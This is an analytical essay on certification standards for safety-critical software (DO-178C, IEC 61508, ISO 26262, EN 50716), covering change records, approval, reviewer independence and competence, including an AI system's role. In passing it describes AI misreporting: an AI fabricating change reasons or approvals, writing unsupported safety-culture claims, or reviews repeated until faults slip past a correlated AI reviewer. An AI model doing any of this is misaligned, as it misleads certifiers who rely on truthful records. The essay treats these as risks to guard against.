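Step 5 works only if every version has its own label. Under section 7 of DO-178C, developers label each item before anyone uses it in other work and give it a new label after any change. *SCMP Sample* (2023), a review checklist for configuration management plans, adds that each item should carry enough information to be identified without the tool that stores it, since people must still be able to recognise it while the aircraft is in service.

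A baseline is a recorded set of item versions that later work can refer to. Developers keep it in a controlled library and protect it from change. Anyone who wants to alter it must go through change control, which produces a new baseline linked to the old one. Often the change starts with a problem report, which describes a fault in the software, a deficient document or a departure from the plans. Reviewers assess how the problem or proposed change affects the system requirements and the software data, inform the safety process, and approve or reject the change. If they approve it, the team repeats the work from the point where the change takes effect. For example, when integration reveals an error caused by a faulty design, the team corrects the design and the code and repeats the associated checks.

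Someone with established authority must release the software before manufacture. The developer archives the data and keeps duplicates in physically separate places. Configuration management continues after certification as long as the equipment is in service.

DO-178C controls some items more strictly than others. It assigns each item to Control Category 1 (CC1) or the lighter Control Category 2 (CC2). CC1 requires thirteen activities, and CC2 requires only six of them:

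| Required for CC1 and CC2 | Required for CC1 only |
|---|---|
| Identification | Baselines |
| Traceability to earlier items | Problem reporting |
| A new label for every change | Recording, approving and tracking changes |
| Retrieval | Change review |
| Protection against unauthorized changes | Status accounting |
| Data retention | Control of storage media and copying |
| | Release |

High-level requirements are always CC1. Test results, problem reports and configuration management records are always CC2. Otherwise, every change record would need an approved change record of its own, without end. Some items move from CC2 to CC1 as criticality rises. The configuration management plan is CC2 at Levels C and D, and low-level requirements, which developers keep in the design description, are CC2 at Level C. Both are CC1 at Levels A and B.

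Nearly all the human decisions are in activities that only CC1 requires, where someone has to approve and close problem reports, decide on changes and authorise the release. Among the activities common to both categories, only protection against unauthorised changes depends on who is acting. A program can provide that protection by checking the account against a list of permissions, which is grade 2. A design system could therefore maintain most CC2 data without asking anyone for a decision.

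IEC 61508 covers the same topics in Part 3, mainly in clause 6.2.3 on software configuration management and clause 7.8 on modification. A modification may start only after an authorised request that states the proposed change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. Part 8 of ISO 26262 describes configuration management (clause 7), change management (clause 8) and documentation management as separate processes. Neither standard sorts items into categories like CC1 and CC2.

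### A change record field by field

Suppose the safety engineers accept the filter in LOW-2 but reject the extra delay. The team decides to read the sensor at intervals of less than 100 milliseconds, so that two readings take no longer than one did before. That changes LOW-1, and the change record might contain these fields:

| Field | Entry | Knowledge about people needed |
|---|---|---|
| Item | LOW-1 | None |
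| Version | 4, replacing 3 | None |
| Reason | The filter in LOW-2 delays the alarm by one reading | None if the reason is technical or someone supplies it; grade 3 or 4 if the system must work out what a person was thinking |
| Impact | CODE-1 and the tests for LOW-1 and HIGH | None |
| Author | Name of the engineer | Grade 1 |
| Approver | Name and role | Grade 1 to copy, grade 2 to check against a list, grade 3 to find out who holds the role |
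| Date | Time recorded by the tool | None |

Carmakers' suppliers record similar fields under Automotive SPICE, a scheme for assessing development processes. UL's *Automotive SPICE Change Request Management SUP10* lists a unique identifier, a description, the person who initiated the request, the reason and a status. It places approval before implementation.

The reason field's requirements vary most. If the design system found the problem itself, it already has the reason, here a calculation about timing. If an engineer asked for the change without giving a reason, or the real reason was something like a customer's dislike of the old alarm, the system could easily generate a plausible technical explanation that might be false, so the safe course is to leave the field blank and ask.

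To fill in the impact field, a program can start at LOW-1 and follow the links to everything that depends on it, but this finds only the effects that someone has linked. Reading the sensor twice as often also takes more processor time, which may slow down a task that has no link to LOW-1, so the AI system needs to analyse the design as well. When developers modify software approved under earlier versions of DO-178, EASA expects them to carry out such a change impact analysis, do the verification it calls for, and summarise the results in the certification plan or the closing summary. This work needs only technical information unless the change affects what operators see or do, in which case the analysis also needs facts about the product's users.

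### Approval as an act

A program can apply an organization's written rules about who may approve a change. The *Concept Description* from Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source automotive project that builds on ISO 26262 Part 8, sets out these rules by role. A contributor creates a change request, analyses it and implements the change. A committer checks it against the project's policies and approves every step except closure, which the project lead approves. Those who can accept or reject a request include the project lead and the safety, security and quality managers. At grade 2, a design system with a current list of role holders can find an eligible approver or reject an ineligible one. It needs grade 3 to work out who is standing in for a manager on leave.

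Knowing these rules perfectly would not give the system authority to approve anything. The approver field records that a particular person made a decision about a particular version at a particular time. If the system enters the name of someone who never made that decision, the record is false, even if the system correctly predicted that the person would agree. Grade 4 knowledge therefore cannot replace approval, and the system can obtain approval without it by sending the request and waiting for the answer.

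A digital signature can enforce the difference by technical means. The approver holds a secret key, and a program combines it with a short code calculated from the exact contents of the record. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the secret key. The check fails if someone changes even one character of the record. The design system can run this check using only labels and numbers, so it needs no more than grade 2 knowledge. The system's developer must keep the secret key out of its reach. The signature shows only that someone used the key, so a manager who signs without reading the record still produces a valid one.

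Existing tools separate preparation from approval. de la Vara and colleagues describe GoedelWorks, a commercial tool that moves each item through the states "Defined", "InWork", "FrozenForApproval" and "Approved". A design system could prepare an item and freeze it for approval, and a person would then have to move it to "Approved".

The archive keeps past change requests together with managers' decisions on them, so it is a less obvious way for an AI system to learn a model of people. To write a new change record, the system needs only the item's technical history, which a developer can supply without the names and decisions.

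### The creator as part of the evidence

Research on safety evidence treats the person who made an item as part of the evidence about it. De la Vara and colleagues define a chain of evidence as a set of related pieces of evidence. Their examples include the agent who created a requirements specification and the test cases that follow from it. An assessor who doubts a specification can follow the chain to its author as well as to its tests.

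SafeTIM, a model by Nair and colleagues, specifies the links that a safety project should record. Each item has a provenance record with a date and a type of event (creation, modification, evaluation, approval or revocation). The model links this record to a participant and stores the participant's name, role, telephone number and email address. An item becomes evidence only when someone uses it to support or challenge a claim, and that use has its own provenance record. A manager may therefore approve a test report as a document while someone else still has to approve it as support for a safety claim.

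All of this personal information is labels that a system can copy or compare. SafeTIM has no field for what a participant believes or is likely to accept. Facts about people can still affect an item's value as evidence. In an example from Nair and colleagues, a review supports the claim that the requirements are accurate, but evidence about the reviewer's competence undermines it. A system needs grade 3 knowledge to link the review to the evidence about competence.

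To test the model, they looked for its elements in documents from one automotive subsystem and two certified railway projects. They found every kind of element, though some were only implicit. In the railway project they used as an illustration, every item had a record of who created it and when, who owned it, and the role and contact details of the person involved. They found no evidence that counted against a claim and no revoked items, possibly because they saw only the final documents. Real projects do keep this information, but three projects are too few to establish how common the practice is, and none were in aviation.

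In the literature review, traceability specifications appeared as evidence in 27 of the 218 studies, activity records (including change request reports and configuration control records) in 18, and configuration management plans in 14. Specifications of what causes hazards appeared in 111. This evidence is broader but less direct, because the counts measure what academics wrote about and 72 per cent of the studies had no validation with practitioners or real project data.

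Practitioners report that much of the work is manual. de la Vara and colleagues summarise a survey of partners in a European certification project. Its 15 respondents identified 27 types of traceability between kinds of evidence, and they chose matrices more often than any other way of managing them. For *Survey on Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis in Practice*, de la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2014) later collected 97 valid responses from 28 countries about how people trace the effects of a change through safety evidence. They found little automation, and the most frequent complaint was insufficient tool support. These answers are more than a decade old, so they are weak evidence about today's tools.

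Respondents most often named the results of manual verification and validation as the evidence that changes affected, a finding that depends less on the tools. When LOW-1 changes, a computer can rerun the timing test in seconds, but an engineer who reviewed the old version may have to review the new one. A design system that proposes many small changes could therefore create a lot of work for human reviewers, even if it fills in every change record itself.

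## Independence between those who make and those who check

For the more critical software, the reviewer named in a record must be someone other than the author. All three standards have such rules, but they require different degrees of separation. DO-178C mostly requires a different person, ISO 26262 also considers whom the two people report to, and IEC 61508 can require an assessor from a separate organization. A program can check these rules against a list of who works where, but the list does not show whether the reviewer will notice the author's mistakes or feel free to report them.

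### DO-178C: a different person, or a tool

DO-178C defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures an objective evaluation. In verification, this means that someone other than the developer checks an item. The two may work for the same company and report to the same manager. LDRA, which sells verification tools, summarises the companion document DO-248C's discussion of independence in its paper *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*. According to this summary, the rule exists to stop one misunderstanding from affecting both the design and the check.

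In the fire alarm from the traceability example, LOW-1 requires the driver to read the sensor at intervals of less than 200 milliseconds. A programmer might take this to mean the average interval and write code that sometimes waits 300 milliseconds. If the same programmer also wrote the test, it would probably measure the average too, and the code would pass. Where the independence rule applies, whoever wrote the source code therefore must not write the tests for its low-level requirements. The same person may write tests for the high-level requirements, because several people usually work on those together. Parameter files need two checks. Someone other than the file's creator verifies it, and another independent reviewer confirms that the verification was sound.

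The definition also allows a developer to use a tool to achieve the equivalent of human verification. For example, an analysis program can check code against the project's coding rules, so no second engineer has to read it for that purpose. LDRA adds that the developer must first qualify the tool, which means showing that people can trust its output. People also write the tools, so verifying a tool can call for independence too. *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), published for information only by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, covers tools at the two strictest qualification levels. It states that whoever wrote the cases for verifying such a tool in its working environment should not have developed the tool.

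Quality assurance staff, who check whether the project follows its own plans, need the authority to ensure that the problems they find are corrected, as well as separation. Rapita Systems, another tool vendor, interprets this in its handbook *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* to mean that no other part of the company can overrule a quality engineer who has found a problem. A company can achieve this by requiring quality assurance to approve each baseline and by ensuring that quality assurance staff do not report to engineering managers. A tool may stand in for a human verifier, but it does not have this authority, which comes from a position in the company.

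### How many DO-178C objectives need independence

Published counts of the DO-178C objectives that require independence differ. The standard's annex tables mark 30 at Level A, 18 at Level B, 5 at Level C and 2 at Level D. Rapita Systems' introductory page gives 33, 21, 8 and 5, which is three more at each level.

The lower figures can be checked by adding up the parts. At Level B, Holloway and Graydon list ten findings that need independence. These include whether the high-level and low-level requirements are accurate and consistent, whether the algorithms are accurate, and whether the source code complies with the low-level requirements. Three measures of test coverage bring the total for verification to thirteen, and five quality assurance objectives make eighteen. The same sum works at the other levels:

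| Level | Verification | Quality assurance | Total | Rapita's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 5 | 30 | 33 |
| B | 13 | 5 | 18 | 21 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Rapita does not explain its three extra objectives. They are probably the three for liaison with the certification authority, since no other group has exactly three objectives at every level. LDRA's list of the annex tables that require independence omits the liaison table, so the lower count is the better one to use.

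The table also shows that DO-178C requires little independence for less critical software. At Levels C and D, people may verify their own work, and only quality assurance has to be separate. At Level A, the independence requirement extends to the tests, so someone independent must confirm that the test procedures are correct and that the team has explained any unexpected results.

### IEC 61508: person, department or organization

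IEC 61508 sets its grades of independence for the functional safety assessment, a review of whether the project has achieved the safety it needs. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes how such an assessment usually works in the process industry. One or two people prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two on the visit and interviews. They check a selection of the main documents, including staff training records, and report what the project must fix. The assessors often come from an outside company.

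Part 4 of the standard defines three grades. An independent person takes no part in the activities of the life-cycle phase under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them. An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for those activities. An independent organization is separate from the responsible organizations in its management and other resources. Part 1 then sets the minimum grade for the design and development phases, including software:

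| Assessor | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Enough | Enough for familiar designs | Not enough | Not enough |
| Independent department | More than the minimum | Needed for harder cases | Enough for familiar designs | Not enough |
| Independent organization | More than the minimum | More than the minimum | Needed for harder cases | Required |

A case is harder if the developers have little experience with similar designs, or if the design is unusually complex or uses new technology. Developers should record the reasons for their choice. A design system could supply the facts about complexity and technology, but the developers' experience is a fact about people, which is grade 3 knowledge.

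IEC allows an "independent organization" to be part of the same company as the developers. Omron, an automation company, reproduces IEC's explanation on a support page about outside certification. A company with its own skilled safety assessors may use them if their management and resources are separate from those of the main development. Smaller companies may need an outside firm even to find an independent person.

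### ISO 26262: four grades from I0 to I3

ISO 26262 applies its grades of independence to "confirmation measures", which are reviews of important safety documents, an audit of the process, and the functional safety assessment.

- **I0:** The project should carry out the measure. If it does, someone other than the author must do so.
- **I1:** The project must carry out the measure, and someone other than the author must do so.
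- **I2:** The checker must come from outside the author's team and must not report to the same direct superior.
- **I3:** The checker must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and release authority, which is the power to approve a product for release.

The functional safety assessment needs I3 at ASIL D, I2 at ASIL C and I0 at ASIL B. ASIL A does not require one. The review of the hazard analysis needs I3 at every ASIL. This is sensible because the hazard analysis determines the ASIL, so a team that rated its own hazards too low would otherwise also reduce the independence required of the reviewer.

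### The rules as tests on an organization chart

Each of these rules compares two people's places in an organization. For an author *a* and a reviewer *r*, the main comparisons are:

- different person: *r* ≠ *a*
- different direct superior: lead(*r*) ≠ lead(*a*)
- different department: dept(*r*) ≠ dept(*a*), with the same comparison for the department's management, its resources and whoever has release authority

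Suppose that A wrote a safety requirement. B reports to the same team lead as A. C works in the same department under another lead. D works in another department, which has its own head and budget and does not answer to the manager who releases A's product. B, C and D have done no work in this phase of the project and are not responsible for it. The rules then allow the following people to check A's work:

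| Rule | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C verification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ISO 26262, I0 or I1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ISO 26262, I2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| ISO 26262, I3 | No | No | Yes |
| IEC 61508, independent person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IEC 61508, independent department | No | No | Yes |
| IEC 61508, independent organization | No | No | Only if D's department counts as a separate organization |

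The table would come out the same if we replaced A, B, C and D with 4071, 2216, 9034 and 5580 and gave the leads and departments arbitrary codes too. The program only has to check whether two codes match, so the comparison is grade 2 work.

The program needs the right data and a precise version of each rule. If B corrected one sentence of the requirement last month, B counts as one of its developers and is not allowed to verify it. The program should therefore use the configuration management records to compare the reviewer with everyone who has worked on the item. It should also use the organization chart as it was on the date of the review, since people change teams.

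A's team lead is a different person from A and reports to someone else, so a program that only compared direct superiors would accept the lead as a reviewer. But I2 requires someone from outside the team, and the lead runs it, so the program also has to check that the reviewer is not the author's lead. IEC 61508 would exclude the lead too, because the lead is directly responsible for the work.

An organisation chart shows only part of quality assurance's authority. A program can follow a quality engineer's reporting line upward and flag any engineering manager it finds there. It can also refuse to release a baseline without the quality engineer's approval. To judge whether senior managers would accept a delay when that approval does not come, it would need to know how they behave.

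If the company's personnel system provides the chart, the design system can stay at grade 2. If the chart is missing or out of date, the design system may need to work out, for example, that D has been on loan to A's team since March, which takes grade 3 knowledge unless the system asks a person.

### Separate people and shared mistakes

The rules assume that a second person will often see what the first one missed. If an author and a reviewer each overlook one fault in ten, the share that gets past both is one in a hundred only when their mistakes are statistically independent. Separating the two people on an organization chart does not make their mistakes independent.

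John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), a study of majority voting among separately written versions of a program. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 versions from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a version only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests.

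They then ran all 27 versions on one million further inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 130 times. In fact, this happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight versions failed together. Some programmers had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

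Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation the year before. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. The average failure rate of one version is then E[θ], where E means the average over all inputs. The probability that two separately written versions both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the probability that two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that one input in a hundred is hard, that half of all versions fail on it, and that no version fails on anything else. A single version then fails on 0.5 per cent of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025 per cent of inputs, but they actually do so on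 0.25 per cent, a hundred times as often. The programmers never spoke to each other, but their versions fail together because they found the same inputs hard.

The same reasoning applies to reviews if x is a fault and θ(x) is the probability that an engineer overlooks it. The faults an author leaves in are mostly easy to overlook, so a reviewer with similar training will probably miss a larger share of them than of faults in general. An ambiguous requirement is especially dangerous because the author and the reviewer work from the same text.

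This extends the 1986 result, which concerned writing programs, not reviewing them. The programmers were students, all working on the same small program, and critics at the time questioned how far the result would apply to industrial projects. The experiment also gives some support to the standards' rule, because on most of the inputs where any version failed, only one did. A second person is therefore worth having, but a developer cannot calculate the remaining risk by multiplying the two people's error rates.

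### Pressure on Boeing's delegated engineers

A reviewer may also see a problem and feel unable to insist that it be fixed. The FAA lets large manufacturers do part of its certification work under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. At Boeing, selected employees check on the FAA's behalf that designs meet the rules, while Boeing continues to pay and manage them. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, official inquiries examined how the scheme had worked on that model. In both accidents, a flight control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

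In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who did certification work on the MAX. It suggested conflicting priorities as a possible cause. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in its final report, published in September 2020. Of the delegated engineers who responded, 39 per cent had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it.

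The committee also described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the delegated engineers knew of this result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

On paper, these engineers had the kind of role that independence rules are meant to create. Each was formally appointed to act for the authority, and comparing names would have shown that the designer and the checker were different people. The pressure came through the company that employed them both. I2 and I3 partly address this problem, since a checker who reports to another manager, in a department with its own resources, has less to fear from the author's superiors.

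Such pressure is hard to remove by reorganising. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that forbids managers to interfere with delegated engineers, and Boeing reorganised the unit in which they work. An expert panel that reviewed the results for the FAA in February 2024 found fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and about whom to lay off first.

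The 737 MAX findings concern certification of the whole aircraft and do not show that anyone broke DO-178C's rule on verification. The MCAS software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements were flawed, as were Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. The case is still strong evidence about independence, because separate inquiries with access to internal documents reached similar conclusions about pressure.

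In this case, a design system that knew nothing about people could have written the same record of author, checker and reporting line as one that understood Boeing's internal politics. The record would not have mentioned the pressure, and none of the three standards has a field for it. An assessor who wants to know whether a reviewer was free to object has to ask people, as in the interviews that Lundteigen describes.

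### A second AI model as the reviewer

If one AI model writes the software, a developer might want a second model to check it, especially since DO-178C accepts tools in verification. Comparing labels does little to establish whether the two models are independent. They have no team lead or department to compare, and their different names do not show how much of their training they share.

Using the same model as both writer and reviewer is the weakest arrangement. Two runs of a model differ only by chance and in what each was given to read, so if the model usually overlooks a fault, the second run will probably miss it too. In Eckhardt and Lee's formula, the writer and the reviewer have the same θ for every fault.

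Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

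Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They wanted a measure of similarity that did not simply reward accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). A chance-adjusted measure subtracts this expected agreement and divides by the most that could remain:

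(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models actually agree on 91 per cent of questions, the result is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure follows this pattern but also accounts for which wrong answers the models favour and how strongly. They found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. They also found that a model acting as judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

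Suppose, using invented figures, that the writing model leaves 100 faults and the reviewing model normally misses one in ten. If the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the writer's, about 10 faults would remain. If half of the faults were of a kind that neither model can detect, the reviewer would miss those 50 and about 5 of the others, leaving about 55, but the review record would look the same in both cases.

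Models may also favour their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models could recognise text they had written and tended to rate it above text that human judges considered equally good. This preference is not always a fault, because a good model's own answer may be better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated justified from unjustified preference by using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where they could check which answer was correct. Much of the self-preference among capable models was justified. But models often preferred their own answers even when those answers were wrong, and stronger models did so more markedly, although they were wrong less often. Having models reason at length before giving a verdict reduced the problem.

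Newer models have since replaced the ones used in these studies, so the exact figures may no longer hold. The studies also used test questions and short tasks, while a reviewer of flight software must compare long documents whose faults may be quite different. Still, the better models had more errors in common, which is a reason for caution because it means that greater accuracy does not by itself make reviewers independent. Human reviewers share mistakes too, as the 1986 experiment suggests, so the comparison that matters is how many of the writer's faults each kind of reviewer finds.

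A developer can measure how well a reviewing model finds a writing model's faults. Engineers take faults the writing model made in earlier work, put them back into requirements and code, and count how many the reviewing model finds. They give the same material to human reviewers for comparison. Invented faults would be less useful because they might be easier to see than those the writing model tends to leave. The test doesn't require either model to have knowledge of people, and it provides evidence of fault detection, which a record of two different names cannot.

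An AI reviewer has no salary to lose, so pressure like that found at Boeing would have to work differently. The engineers who run the reviewer could change its instructions, replace it with a more lenient model or repeat the review until the work passes. The result would be an example of Kumar and Garrabrant's outer-loop optimization, since each rejected attempt helps to select work whose faults the reviewer cannot detect. To prevent this, a company can put people outside the author's department in control of the reviewing model and keep a record of every run, including failed ones. The organization-chart tests would then apply to the people who control the model.

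## Roles, competence and responsibility for safety

Independence rules compare two people's places in an organization. A developer may also have to show that each of them is competent and that somebody is responsible for the safety of the result. DO-178C requires the least evidence of this kind. IEC 61508 requires evidence about everyone with a safety-related responsibility, and ISO 26262 also requires evidence about a company's culture and its agreements with suppliers.

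### DO-178C and the applicant's organization

The scope section of DO-178B excluded the structure of the applicant's organization, the division of responsibilities between applicant and suppliers, and the qualifications of staff. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists two changes to that section in DO-178C. One extends the document to propellers and auxiliary power units, and the other concerns the classification of firmware. The exclusions therefore appear to remain, and DO-178C sets no minimum for a programmer's training or experience. In Europe, EASA fills part of this gap by requiring approved design organizations to have enough experienced staff with suitable authority.

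The applicant still has to describe some of its organization in its plans. The verification plan states who is responsible for each part of verification, and the quality assurance plan states the authority, responsibility and independence of quality assurance. *PSAC Sample* (2022), a specimen certification plan, has headings for the program manager, each team, and the organizational independence of quality assurance. These entries don't have to be names, and Patmos Engineering's *The Top 3 Types of Information Typically Missing from DO-178C Plans* advises applicants to identify whoever does each task by role or function. A design system that receives the list of roles needs only grade 1 knowledge to put it in the plan.

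Revision C has many more requirements about suppliers than revision B. The applicant must plan how to oversee suppliers, apply configuration management to their work, and explain in the closing summary how their processes and outputs complied with the plans. The applicant's quality assurance staff must also provide assurance that suppliers follow the approved plans. They may delegate the checks to the supplier's quality assurance staff, but the FAA expects the applicant to authorise the supplier's processes and keep evidence that it has evaluated the supplier's quality assurance. Avionics work often passes through several tiers of companies, and Honeywell's *Regulatory Compliance in Multi-Tier Supplier Networks* set out to assess weaknesses in the guidelines for such projects.

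A program can check that an evaluation exists for every supplier on a list, which is grade 2 work. To carry out the evaluation, someone has to find out who does the checking at the supplier and decide whether to rely on them.

### IEC 61508: documented competence

Clause 6 of IEC 61508 Part 1 requires any organization responsible for a safety-related system, or for a phase of its life cycle, to appoint one or more people to take overall responsibility. The organization must also identify everyone who carries out, verifies or assesses the work, and tell them clearly what they are responsible for.

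The standard requires all these people to have training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications appropriate to their duties. The organization must have procedures for keeping their competence up to date and must document each person's competence. Much of this was only advice in an annex in the first edition, but the 2010 edition made it a requirement.

The standard requires the organization to consider whether a person's competence suits the particular application, rather than setting a fixed qualification for each job. The organization must take into account the consequences of a failure, the SIL, the novelty of the design, the amount of supervision and the relevance of earlier experience. Suppose an engineer has spent ten years on pump controllers and a manager wants her to design a SIL 3 system that shuts off a burner when its flame goes out. An AI design system can report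 the ten years from her personnel file and use its technical knowledge to list what the two kinds of controller have in common. But whether she will recognize an unfamiliar hazard, or ask for help when she needs it, depends on what she is like as an engineer.

### ISO 26262: culture, safety managers and suppliers

Part 2 of ISO 26262 has the widest reach of the three standards. It requires a company to create and maintain a safety culture that supports functional safety. An annex gives examples of good and bad signs. Bad signs include cost and schedule always taking priority over safety, managers filling review groups with people who will agree, and colleagues treating anyone who objects as disloyal. In a good culture, people can trace who is accountable for each safety decision, and the company rewards those who raise problems.

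A design system can count how many safety concerns employees raised and how many the company resolved, but a low number of concerns may mean either that the product is sound or that people are afraid to speak. Boeing's internal survey gave more direct evidence because engineers answered questions about pressure. A system could copy the results of such a survey at grade 1. It could also write a convincing description of a healthy culture without any survey, and an assessor would have little chance of telling from the text alone whether it was true.

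The company must also ensure that everyone in the safety life cycle has skills and qualifications that match their responsibilities. It appoints a project manager and a safety manager for each project. The safety manager plans and coordinates the safety activities and maintains the safety plan. For each activity, the plan gives its purpose, its dependence on other activities, the person responsible, the resources and timing, and the documents it should produce.

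Carmakers buy many components that contain software, so clause 5 of Part 8 requires customer and supplier to divide the work in a "development interface agreement". The agreement names the safety managers on both sides, assigns activities to each company, and lists the information and documents they will exchange. Before choosing a supplier, the customer must evaluate each candidate's ability to develop comparable products at the required ASIL, for example from past performance and earlier safety assessments.

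### EN 50716: which roles one person may combine

The railway standard, EN 50716, gives more explicit rules about roles. CENELEC, a European standards body for electrical engineering, published it in 2023 as the successor to EN 50128. It defines roles including requirements manager, designer, implementer, tester, integrator, verifier, validator and assessor, and an annex sets out the responsibilities and key competencies for each.

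Like its predecessor, EN 50128, EN 50716 limits which roles one person may combine. Under EN 50128, at SIL 3 and 4, one person may manage the requirements for a component, design it and write the code. That person may not test or integrate it, but a second person may do both. The validator, who judges whether the finished software meets its users' needs, must not report to the project manager. The validator may also act as verifier only if another competent and equally independent person reviews the verification documents and the assessor approves the arrangement.

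A company can express most of these rules as a list of forbidden pairs of roles, such as implementer and tester. Checking the rules is grade 2 work, in which a program collects each person's roles on each component and looks for a forbidden pair.

| Standard | Competence of staff | Appointments | Combining roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Outside its scope | Responsibilities set out in the plans, usually by role | Restricted where an objective requires independence |
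| IEC 61508 | Documented for each responsible person | One or more people with overall responsibility | Restricted mainly for the assessor |
| ISO 26262 | Matched to responsibilities across the safety life cycle | Project manager and safety manager | Restricted for confirmation measures |
| EN 50716 | Listed for each role | Defined software roles | Restricted role by role |

A stricter standard can be easier for a design system to apply if the system knows little about people. A program can apply EN 50716's role restrictions using only role labels, but ISO 26262 has a broader requirement for sufficient skill, and somebody must decide how much is sufficient.

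### Reporting a fact and judging a person

Competence records contain both facts and judgements. A system can copy from a training record the fact that an engineer passed a course on 4 March without understanding what a course is. The judgement that she is fit to review SIL 3 software is partly a prediction of how she will decide in situations that have not yet arisen, and making it well requires grade 4 knowledge.

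The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) shows how much judgement can be involved in evaluating competence. This British guidance covers assessors, whose work differs from that of developers, and divides competence into technical skills, knowledge and behaviour. CVs, training records and qualifications can support claims about the first two, though the group warns that evidence of training is not sufficient. Behaviour includes integrity, resistance to inappropriate influence and the ability to recognise when one's independence is at risk, none of which a certificate can reliably establish. A buyer of assessment services may interview the assessors, but the group adds that the buyer must be competent enough to judge the assessors' competence.

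The same division between facts and judgements runs through safety plans and customer-supplier agreements:

| Record | What the writer must know | Where it comes from | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence record | Qualifications, courses and previous posts | Personnel and training files | 1 |
| Competence record | Whether these meet a written minimum | The company's description of the role | 2 |
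| Competence record | Whether the person is fit for this task | A manager familiar with the person's work | 4 to judge, 1 to copy the manager's decision |
| Safety plan | Activities, their order and the documents they produce | The standard and the design | None |
| Safety plan | Who is responsible for each activity | The project manager's appointments | 1 to copy, 3 to find out who is available |
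| Safety plan | How long each person's work will take | Estimates from the team, or records of earlier projects | 1 to copy an estimate, 3 to make one |
| Customer-supplier agreement | Technical data and documents to exchange | Both companies' engineers | None |
| Customer-supplier agreement | The two safety managers | Each company's appointment | 1 |
| Customer-supplier agreement | Which company does each activity | Negotiation | 1 to record the result, 4 to negotiate |
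| Customer-supplier agreement | Whether the supplier is capable | Past performance, assessment reports and visits | 2 to check that the evidence exists, 3 or 4 to judge it |

The demands on an AI system can change within one negotiated document. A supplier may refuse to hand over its source code but agree to let the customer's engineers inspect it on site. To propose that compromise before anyone mentions it, a system would have to anticipate what each side would accept. Once the companies have agreed, the system only has to write down the terms.

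A manager who declares an engineer fit for a task takes responsibility for that decision, as an approver does for a change. A system must therefore not infer fitness from the engineer's past work and record it under the manager's name. The inference might be technically easy, since the change history could show whose code contained the most faults, but it would also give the system a model of each engineer. A developer can avoid this by asking the manager for the decision.

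### People in a formal model of IEC 61508

We can estimate how much of a compliance file concerns people by counting the kinds of information in it. In *Characterizing the Chain of Evidence for Software Safety Cases* (2010), Panesar-Walawege, Sabetzadeh and colleagues diagrammed the software evidence that IEC 61508 requires as classes and the relationships between them. A class is a kind of thing, such as a hazard, a requirement or a test report. The fire alarm requirements used earlier to illustrate traceability come from their work.

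The model groups its classes into ten packages, and the developer's people belong to the one on process. An agent is either an individual or an organization, identified by a role such as supplier or operator. Agents carry out activities, which take documents and other artifacts as inputs and produce new ones. Agents can also be directly responsible for artifacts. Each activity requires certain competences and each agent has certain competences, so a program can compare the two:

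R(a) ⊆ P(g)

Here R(a) is the set of competences that activity *a* requires, and P(g) is the set that agent *g* has, including any that a broader competence covers. Suppose testing the sensor driver requires "unit testing" and "C programming", and engineer 4071 has "embedded software development", which the company has defined as covering both. The engineer passes the check, but the program has only matched labels, which is grade 2 work. Someone else decided that 4071 deserved the label and that it covered unit testing.

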